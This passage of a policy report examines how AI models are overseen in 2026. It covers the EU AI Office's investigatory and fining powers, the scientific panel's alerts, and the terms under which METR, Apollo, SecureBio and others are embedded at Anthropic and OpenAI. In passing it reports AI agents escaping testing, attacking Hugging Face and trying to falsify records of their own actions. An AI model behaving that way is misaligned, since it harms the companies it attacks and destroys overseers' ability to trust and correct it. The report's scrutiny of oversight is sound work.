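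Hatheway argues that CAISI isn't independent of industry either, citing the voluntary agreements and its role as the industry's point of contact. The agreements do give companies influence over access. Being the point of contact is weaker evidence, because an office can answer companies' questions and still evaluate their models honestly. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which might mean that it values a competent tester or that it expects a lenient one. The terms OpenAI proposed help show which explanation is more likely.

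### What a statute would change

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require developers to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, so companies could no longer refuse. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found two large limits in the plan. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's force would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. If companies submitted ten models in a year and CAISI had the staff to finish only six evaluations on time, the other four could legally be released without a completed evaluation.

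Khan also points out that the plan would have CAISI develop its test methods with the companies it tests. The companies have much of the expertise, which is a practical reason to involve them, but this also gives them a say in what counts as a pass. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter regime, like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Under that regime, the tester would become a regulator or at least work for one.

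None of these powers would protect an institute from its own government. If CAISI could demand access to every model and still needed the White House's permission to publish, it would learn more but might not tell the public any more than it does now. Protecting an institute's independence requires separate rules, such as a fixed term for the director, a budget set for several years, and a duty to publish findings and explain every redaction.

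Britain already has an independent monitor that isn't a regulator. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which a 2011 act put on a statutory footing, produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. It has a legal right to the government information it needs, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without a parliamentary committee's consent, but it can't order the chancellor to raise a tax. A similar law could give the AI Security Institute a right to test models and publish the results while leaving release decisions to others. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make the companies' voluntary commitments binding, but the government has not yet done so.

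A US statute might protect less than it appears to. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a government agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

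## The European AI Office: a regulator with power to compel and fine

The British and American institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees, but the European AI Office can require a developer to allow testing. The Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

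A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, have a policy for following EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failure could harm health, safety or public security across the EU.

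### From a question to a fine

Suppose researchers find that a chatbot sold in Europe will, with a little extra prompting, plan a break-in to a hospital's network. Its provider has told the AI Office that its filters prevent this. An independent monitor could publish the researchers' evidence and ask the provider to comment, but the Office can require the provider to answer its questions.

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the provider must supply, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Here the Office might ask for the provider's own hacking tests and its records of users who got round the filters. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal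 request.

If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and has been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. METR, by contrast, could run only one of the two models in the OpenAI break-in. The provider has some protection, since the Commission must specify the access it wants and ask only for what suits the purpose of the evaluation.

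*Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk, such as stronger filters, if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses these requests risks a fine. The provider can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of going further. *Article 94*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law. The Commission must state its grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

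Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as an escalating sequence, but the Commission can skip steps. Article 93 mentions an evaluation only for measures that reduce a systemic risk, not for restricting or recalling a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Interim measures require only a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

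To impose a fine under *Article 101*, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider of the hospital chatbot tested its filters competently but missed this weakness, it might escape a fine and still have to fix the filters. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions. The provider can appeal a fine to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

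### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The companies in this table are invented.

| Provider | Turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75 per cent |
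| Large | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3 per cent |

The small provider could in theory be fined three-quarters of a year's turnover, but this is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. For most other breaches of the Act, Article 99 caps small companies' fines at the lower of the two limits, but the original text of Article 101 makes no such exception.

Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If the large provider had a turnover of only €10 billion the year before, the maximum would be €300 million, or 0.75 per cent of its current turnover. A company like that probably has more to fear from losing the European market than from the fine.

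### What the Office did between August and December 2026

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

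Mondaq divides the requests into two sets. One, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission didn't name any of the companies. It confirmed on 1 September that the requests could lead to formal investigations, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

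According to Mätzler, the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, as Mondaq explains. Providers of general-purpose models would be unwise to rely on that, because under Article 91 they "shall supply" the information.

Some leading developers may have received no letter. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them (interview reported in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Relying on such talks saves work, but it lets one company answer privately what a competitor must answer formally, under threat of a fine. Outsiders can't tell whether the Office asked both companies the same questions.

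The Commission's language became tougher in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about the OpenAI incidents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration, since most of its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, don't apply until December 2027. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

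In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins and whether these had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine for any general-purpose model. (On 2 December it sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) makes clear that these came under a different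 law, the Digital Services Act.)

### A gap for models in testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents reached real companies, but nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face, so the exemption may still apply.

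Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when OpenAI tested it, if it was on sale in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available there.

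Most of the agents in the attack ran on the other model, which OpenAI never intended to release. A regulator that can recall products may therefore have little power over the model that did most of the damage, but METR could examine that model's records because OpenAI agreed to share them. The courts may interpret the Act more broadly, but until they do, monitors with voluntary access could be the only outsiders who see some of the riskiest systems.

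### The scientific panel and its alerts

A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission selects the members for their scientific or technical expertise and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography.

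Members must be independent of every AI provider and can't take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. They must also declare their interests publicly, whereas the UN panel's declarations can stay private.

The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After telling the board of member states, the Commission can use its powers to investigate.

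The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert from the panel, and it can also investigate a systemic risk without one, so an alert has limited legal effect. It does give the Commission a recognised ground for evaluating a model under Article 92. It can also lead the Commission to designate a model under Article 52 as one with systemic risk, which makes the provider subject to the duties in Article 55. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on its behalf, which gives it indirect access to a power that no independent monitor has.

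This makes the panel hard to classify. It can't give orders, so it isn't a regulator. It also doesn't fully fit the definition of a monitor, because monitors publish what they find and Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert. An alert can still describe a risk without recommending a response. In the hospital case, the panel would describe how the chatbot behaved and why this suggests an EU-wide risk, and the Commission would decide whether to test or restrict the model.

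"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which makes sense when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. If an alert automatically took a model off the market, the experts would need much better evidence, and companies would have much more reason to pressure them. The Commission's discretion protects the panel from some of that pressure, but it also lets the Commission ignore an alert without telling the public. Requiring publication of each alert, redacted where necessary, and of the Commission's response would largely solve this problem.

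The panel's second role, supplying evaluators, is more awkward. The Commission can appoint panel members directly, without the open call that other experts normally go through. A member could therefore support an alert about a model and then test that model to check the alert. The Commission's implementing regulation requires it to consider an expert's earlier appointments as an evaluator, but doesn't mention support for an alert. It would be better, and easy, to choose someone who took no part in the decision to support the alert.

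None of this has been tested much. The panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Bloomberg's account of the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic mentions no alert, and the companies' own disclosures were probably enough to prompt the questions.

### What the power costs

A regulator has to prove more than a monitor does before it can act. METR could publish a very uncertain best guess about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, but the Commission couldn't fine a company on that basis. The Commission is also slower. METR had finished its visits to OpenAI by mid-August, two months before the Commission asked the company about the same break-in.

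Appeals can take far longer. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion under competition law, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that annulled the fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each new step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period is paused while a case is in court.

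The public may also learn less from a regulator than from a monitor. METR reported how many agents joined the attack and what it thought they were trying to do, while the Commission has published none of the companies' answers. The Commission must protect business secrets in the documents it collects for proceedings. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions, but the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document, and can overrule them as long as it gives its reasons.

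Staffing also constrains the Office. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those 40 are less than half the number of technical staff at the UK's institute, which has no law to enforce. The EU's cybersecurity agency gives the Commission some help, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office also asked outside experts about evaluations by assessors who work inside companies.

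Many people with the expertise to help the Commission also have links to AI companies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this problem. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Before appointing METR, for example, it would have to consider METR's access agreements and free credits. The rule doesn't automatically exclude organizations with such links, which seems sensible because a strict ban could leave very few candidates with experience of frontier models.

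A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may remove the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. That should stop providers from using objections to get rid of demanding experts.

The Office is less well protected from politics. It belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians, so it isn't independent of government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warns that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The Commission doesn't always yield to such pressure. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, according to etailment. It received the AI companies' replies only in late November, so a delay until January wouldn't show that it had yielded on AI.

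### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

Companies can also try to influence a regulator before it has a case to decide. The Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that follow it can more easily show that they comply, so its wording matters a great deal.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, reported that model providers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the Code, while civil society groups had much less access. The Commission had announced these workshops before the drafting began. It said the Code was mainly for providers, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Code's focus on providers is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason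 to consult them separately.

The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, sent in March 2025, criticises the substance of the draft Code. It cites EU court rulings that lawmakers must set essential rules in legislation and can't delegate them. It also points out that the Act's account of systemic risks includes discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes, so the Code shouldn't make those risks optional. The draft doesn't show who asked for them to be optional.

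The separate workshops gave the companies a route for influence, but they do not yet establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Comparing each draft with the companies' written requests would provide stronger evidence.

Industry also lobbied openly. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules on general-purpose models. Regnier replied that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. The general-purpose rules took effect that August and became enforceable a year later, as the Act had planned. The AI Office now enforces them against OpenAI and its competitors. The companies did get much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems. The EU later postponed most of those rules by a year or more, and the Commission cited delays to the technical standards that companies would need.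 By November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk.

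## Assessors embedded in the companies by contract

The European AI Office can order a company to open a model to outsiders, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside assessors by contract. These embedded assessors work inside an AI company for a period, and the contract sets their access. Most of the models they examine are being trained, tested or used only by the company's own staff.

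### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said the evaluators should also have "editorial independence".

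The pledges did not specify which employee they referred to. A junior engineer may see one team's code, while someone on the risk team may read incident reports from the whole company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the access in more detail. Evaluators observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, as well as how its models behave.

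On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes it as voluntary, with no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also seems easier to satisfy than the pledges. OpenAI summarises its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", and an auditor could do one in a short visit, without employee-like access.

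The negotiations with assessors were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position towards some assessors, according to one of the two. The companies feared that assessors would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets, but an assessor who has seen only one company can't easily tell whether its safeguards are unusually weak.

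Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

### Accenture, evaluator and business partner

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and red-team the models (attack them to find weaknesses). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

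Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture uses the broader phrase "AI safety" in its press release. Neither presents it as a fee for the evaluations. Spread evenly, Accenture's share would be at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

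So Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract, but it has more at stake in the rest of its business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also planned to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture where they would design AI products for its clients. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, it would give those clients a reason not to buy. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, which makes it harder to keep the evaluators separate from the people selling Claude.

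None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient. Accenture says that Faculty has tested models for several leading AI companies, and Faculty could lose that work if it became known for lenient testing. The agreement also leaves Accenture free to evaluate other developers and Anthropic free to bring in other evaluators. But readers of a favourable report from Faculty will have no easy way to tell whether the business relationship affected it. It would help if Faculty's team answered to someone outside the Claude practice, and if Anthropic published the terms of the contract.

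Anthropic seems to accept that paying its own evaluator is a poor long-term arrangement. The Tribune reports that the company wants governments or a pooled fund to eventually provide the money, as it proposed in June.

### METR, SecureBio and three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started working inside the company. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can tell the METR staff whatever they would tell a colleague working on misalignment risk, with three exceptions.

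The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is worried about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Because of the risk of leaks, the six evaluators work separately from METR's other staff, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

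METR had discussed running a pilot at its own expense. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

These terms are better than the ones for METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic's pace of research, where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. How much better depends on what the "narrow" categories cover. Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive information include details of its computing power and training. If one of the categories covers both, a future report on the pace of research could lose much the same evidence as the last one.

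NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-level system with METR at the top.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions the assessor can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

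SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having done a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has good reason to make sure the published review won't help anyone build a weapon. It could do that by redacting the dangerous details, but a right to approve the whole review also lets it block an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

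Only METR had reached the third level by mid-October, so Accenture was below it. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Accenture as an embedded evaluator and described such evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. The discrepancy may only mean that the partnership was at an early stage, but it also shows that readers can infer little about what an assessor can see from the word "embedded".

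### Anthropic's own test of independence

In the October announcement, Anthropic set four conditions for outsiders who evaluate frontier models. They need expertise, including the ability to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They need enough access to learn how the company trained a model and how its safeguards work, and they must be free to publish. They must also be independent, which Clubic summarises as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

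METR comes closest to meeting all four. It relies on Anthropic for access, desks and computers, which is arguably an operational dependence, but every embedded assessor will have that problem. SecureBio doesn't have the freedom to publish. Accenture is harder to classify. It isn't independent on a strict reading, since Anthropic pays for its evaluations and the two companies run a business group together, but it passes on a looser one because a firm with $70 billion in revenue hardly depends on any single customer.

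The looser reading misses the point of the condition, because an assessor can have a stake in a company's success without depending on the company. A clearer rule would either forbid an assessor from doing other business with the company it assesses or require it to disclose the value of that business. A ban would force Anthropic to choose between using Accenture as an evaluator and using it as a sales partner. If the rule only required disclosure, Anthropic could keep Accenture in both roles, and readers would at least know how much the partnership was worth.

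Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's team is also smaller. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed as a result.

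That seems right, but most audits have the same problem, and auditors deal with it by sampling. It is worse here if the public can't tell which parts of the company the team didn't examine. METR has promised to describe its scope, access and limitations in its report, and it would be useful to include a list of what it didn't have time to examine.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI over contact with outsiders became public before the company had announced any embedded assessors. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

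Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason for the firing only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR", and provided no details. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and suspected that the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being told in an exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted an employee who talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. The quoted posts include no similar account from Wang, who wrote that the message to remaining staff was clear: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

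OpenAI denied this on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said there had been a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

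The two sides may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI could have objected to what Korbak told METR, as Korbak says it did, and sincerely regarded the disclosure as mishandling sensitive information. The dispute would then be about whether Korbak had the right to share the information. Outsiders can't settle that because OpenAI hasn't said what the three disclosed, to whom or when. Companies often keep such details private, and the former employees have just lost their jobs, which may affect their accounts.

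The dismissals could make assessors' work harder even if OpenAI was right. An employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive will probably say less to an outsider after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. Anthropic's rule is much easier for a nervous engineer to follow, because staff can share anything they would share with a risk colleague except for three listed categories.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced the following month.

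### Four agreements on different terms

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, research organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, depending on the evaluation. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training).

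The terms vary a great deal, as the announcements quoted on thezvi show. Mother Jones calls METR's access undefined and Goodfire's details the vaguest of the four. A dash in the table means the term remained unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | What happens inside models during training |
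| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, records of the models' actions, monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Interviews | Approved staff, and others on request | — | Approved researchers | — |
| Redaction and publication | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | — | No public results about internal-only models | Findings published as the work goes on |
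| Staff statements | Only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can prove them | — | — | — |
| Main audience | The public | The public | The public | OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit, because Apollo checks four stated claims. The claims are that training gave models no incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developer), that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's agents tried over the summer to falsify records of their own actions, so some of these claims may well fail.

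Apollo will also have far more time than METR had in the summer. Six people working full-time for four months would put in about 520 working days in total, compared with 18 for METR's team.

METR's new assignment concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within one very large training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, but they have not yet settled the scope of that second assessment.

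Goodfire is closer to a contractor than to an auditor or a monitor. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to fix problems. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much evidence of whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

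### What Apollo can do with a conversation

The most unusual terms cover what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any it found. If the records were incomplete for other reasons, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo couldn't resolve a question about monitoring, but they might never learn what the engineer had reported.

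The rule is reasonable, because engineers can be wrong about what another team did and Apollo could do real harm by publishing a rumour as a finding. Asking OpenAI for its version is good practice, and journalists do much the same before they publish. But if the company refuses to comment, a journalist can still publish a well-sourced story, while Apollo can't publish on the basis of a staff member's account alone.

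The request could also identify the engineer. OpenAI approves the list of employees whom Apollo can interview, so if only three people on the list knew about the monitoring system, OpenAI could quickly work out who had mentioned it. Someone who isn't on the list has even less privacy. If they approach Apollo, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer with the most worrying information is probably the one who least wants the company to know about the meeting.

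OpenAI could reduce this problem without giving up its right to check facts. It could let Apollo speak privately to anybody who agrees and ask for confirmation of several facts at a time, so that no request points to one person. OpenAI could also promise in writing not to look for the source.

The rules on redaction are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

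### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might find a problem that nobody had thought to mention in an interview.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements to their access in the week of the dismissals, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams, which could let it exclude people known for harsh reports.

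OpenAI has also conceded one of the criticisms. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour by a company's models, with code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than this proposal.

Thezvi's more fundamental objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce is a partial exception, since it will examine whether OpenAI's tests are good enough, but the other three will mainly study models. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning that managers ignored a safety team's advice before releasing it. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's practices as well as its models.

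OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that this is a first phase. It says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the assessors helped shape them. The assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI expects to "deepen these relationships over time".

The security argument is serious. A stolen checkpoint or training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and each assessor is another possible way in. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and they later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably ask what had changed before giving METR more access.

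Security doesn't explain all the restrictions. Anthropic has secrets of similar value, and it gave METR's six assessors company computers and internal tools on terms close to those of its own risk staff. Making Apollo read documents on an OpenAI computer protects secrets, and a rule that OpenAI must know about any conversation with an unapproved employee may too, but that rule also lets the company find out who is talking.

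METR's proposals for outside assessments offer a fairer standard than a promise as loose as "employee-like". On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement does well on openness, because it lets Apollo explain redactions, refusals to confirm statements and questions it couldn't assess, but it does badly on private interviews. Transluce won't be able to publish results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to learn about. At Anthropic, SecureBio's agreement fails on publication, and METR's agreement comes closest to what METR asked for.

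OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and they may well satisfy it, since the accord sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge. They don't fulfil the pledge, but four contracts with capable organisations are still far better than a promise alone. OpenAI could close much of the gap in its next round. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access to OpenAI's tests and information about how the results affect release decisions. If OpenAI goes through with it, Transluce would come closer to checking the company as well as its models.

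## California, Illinois and the market for licensed private auditors

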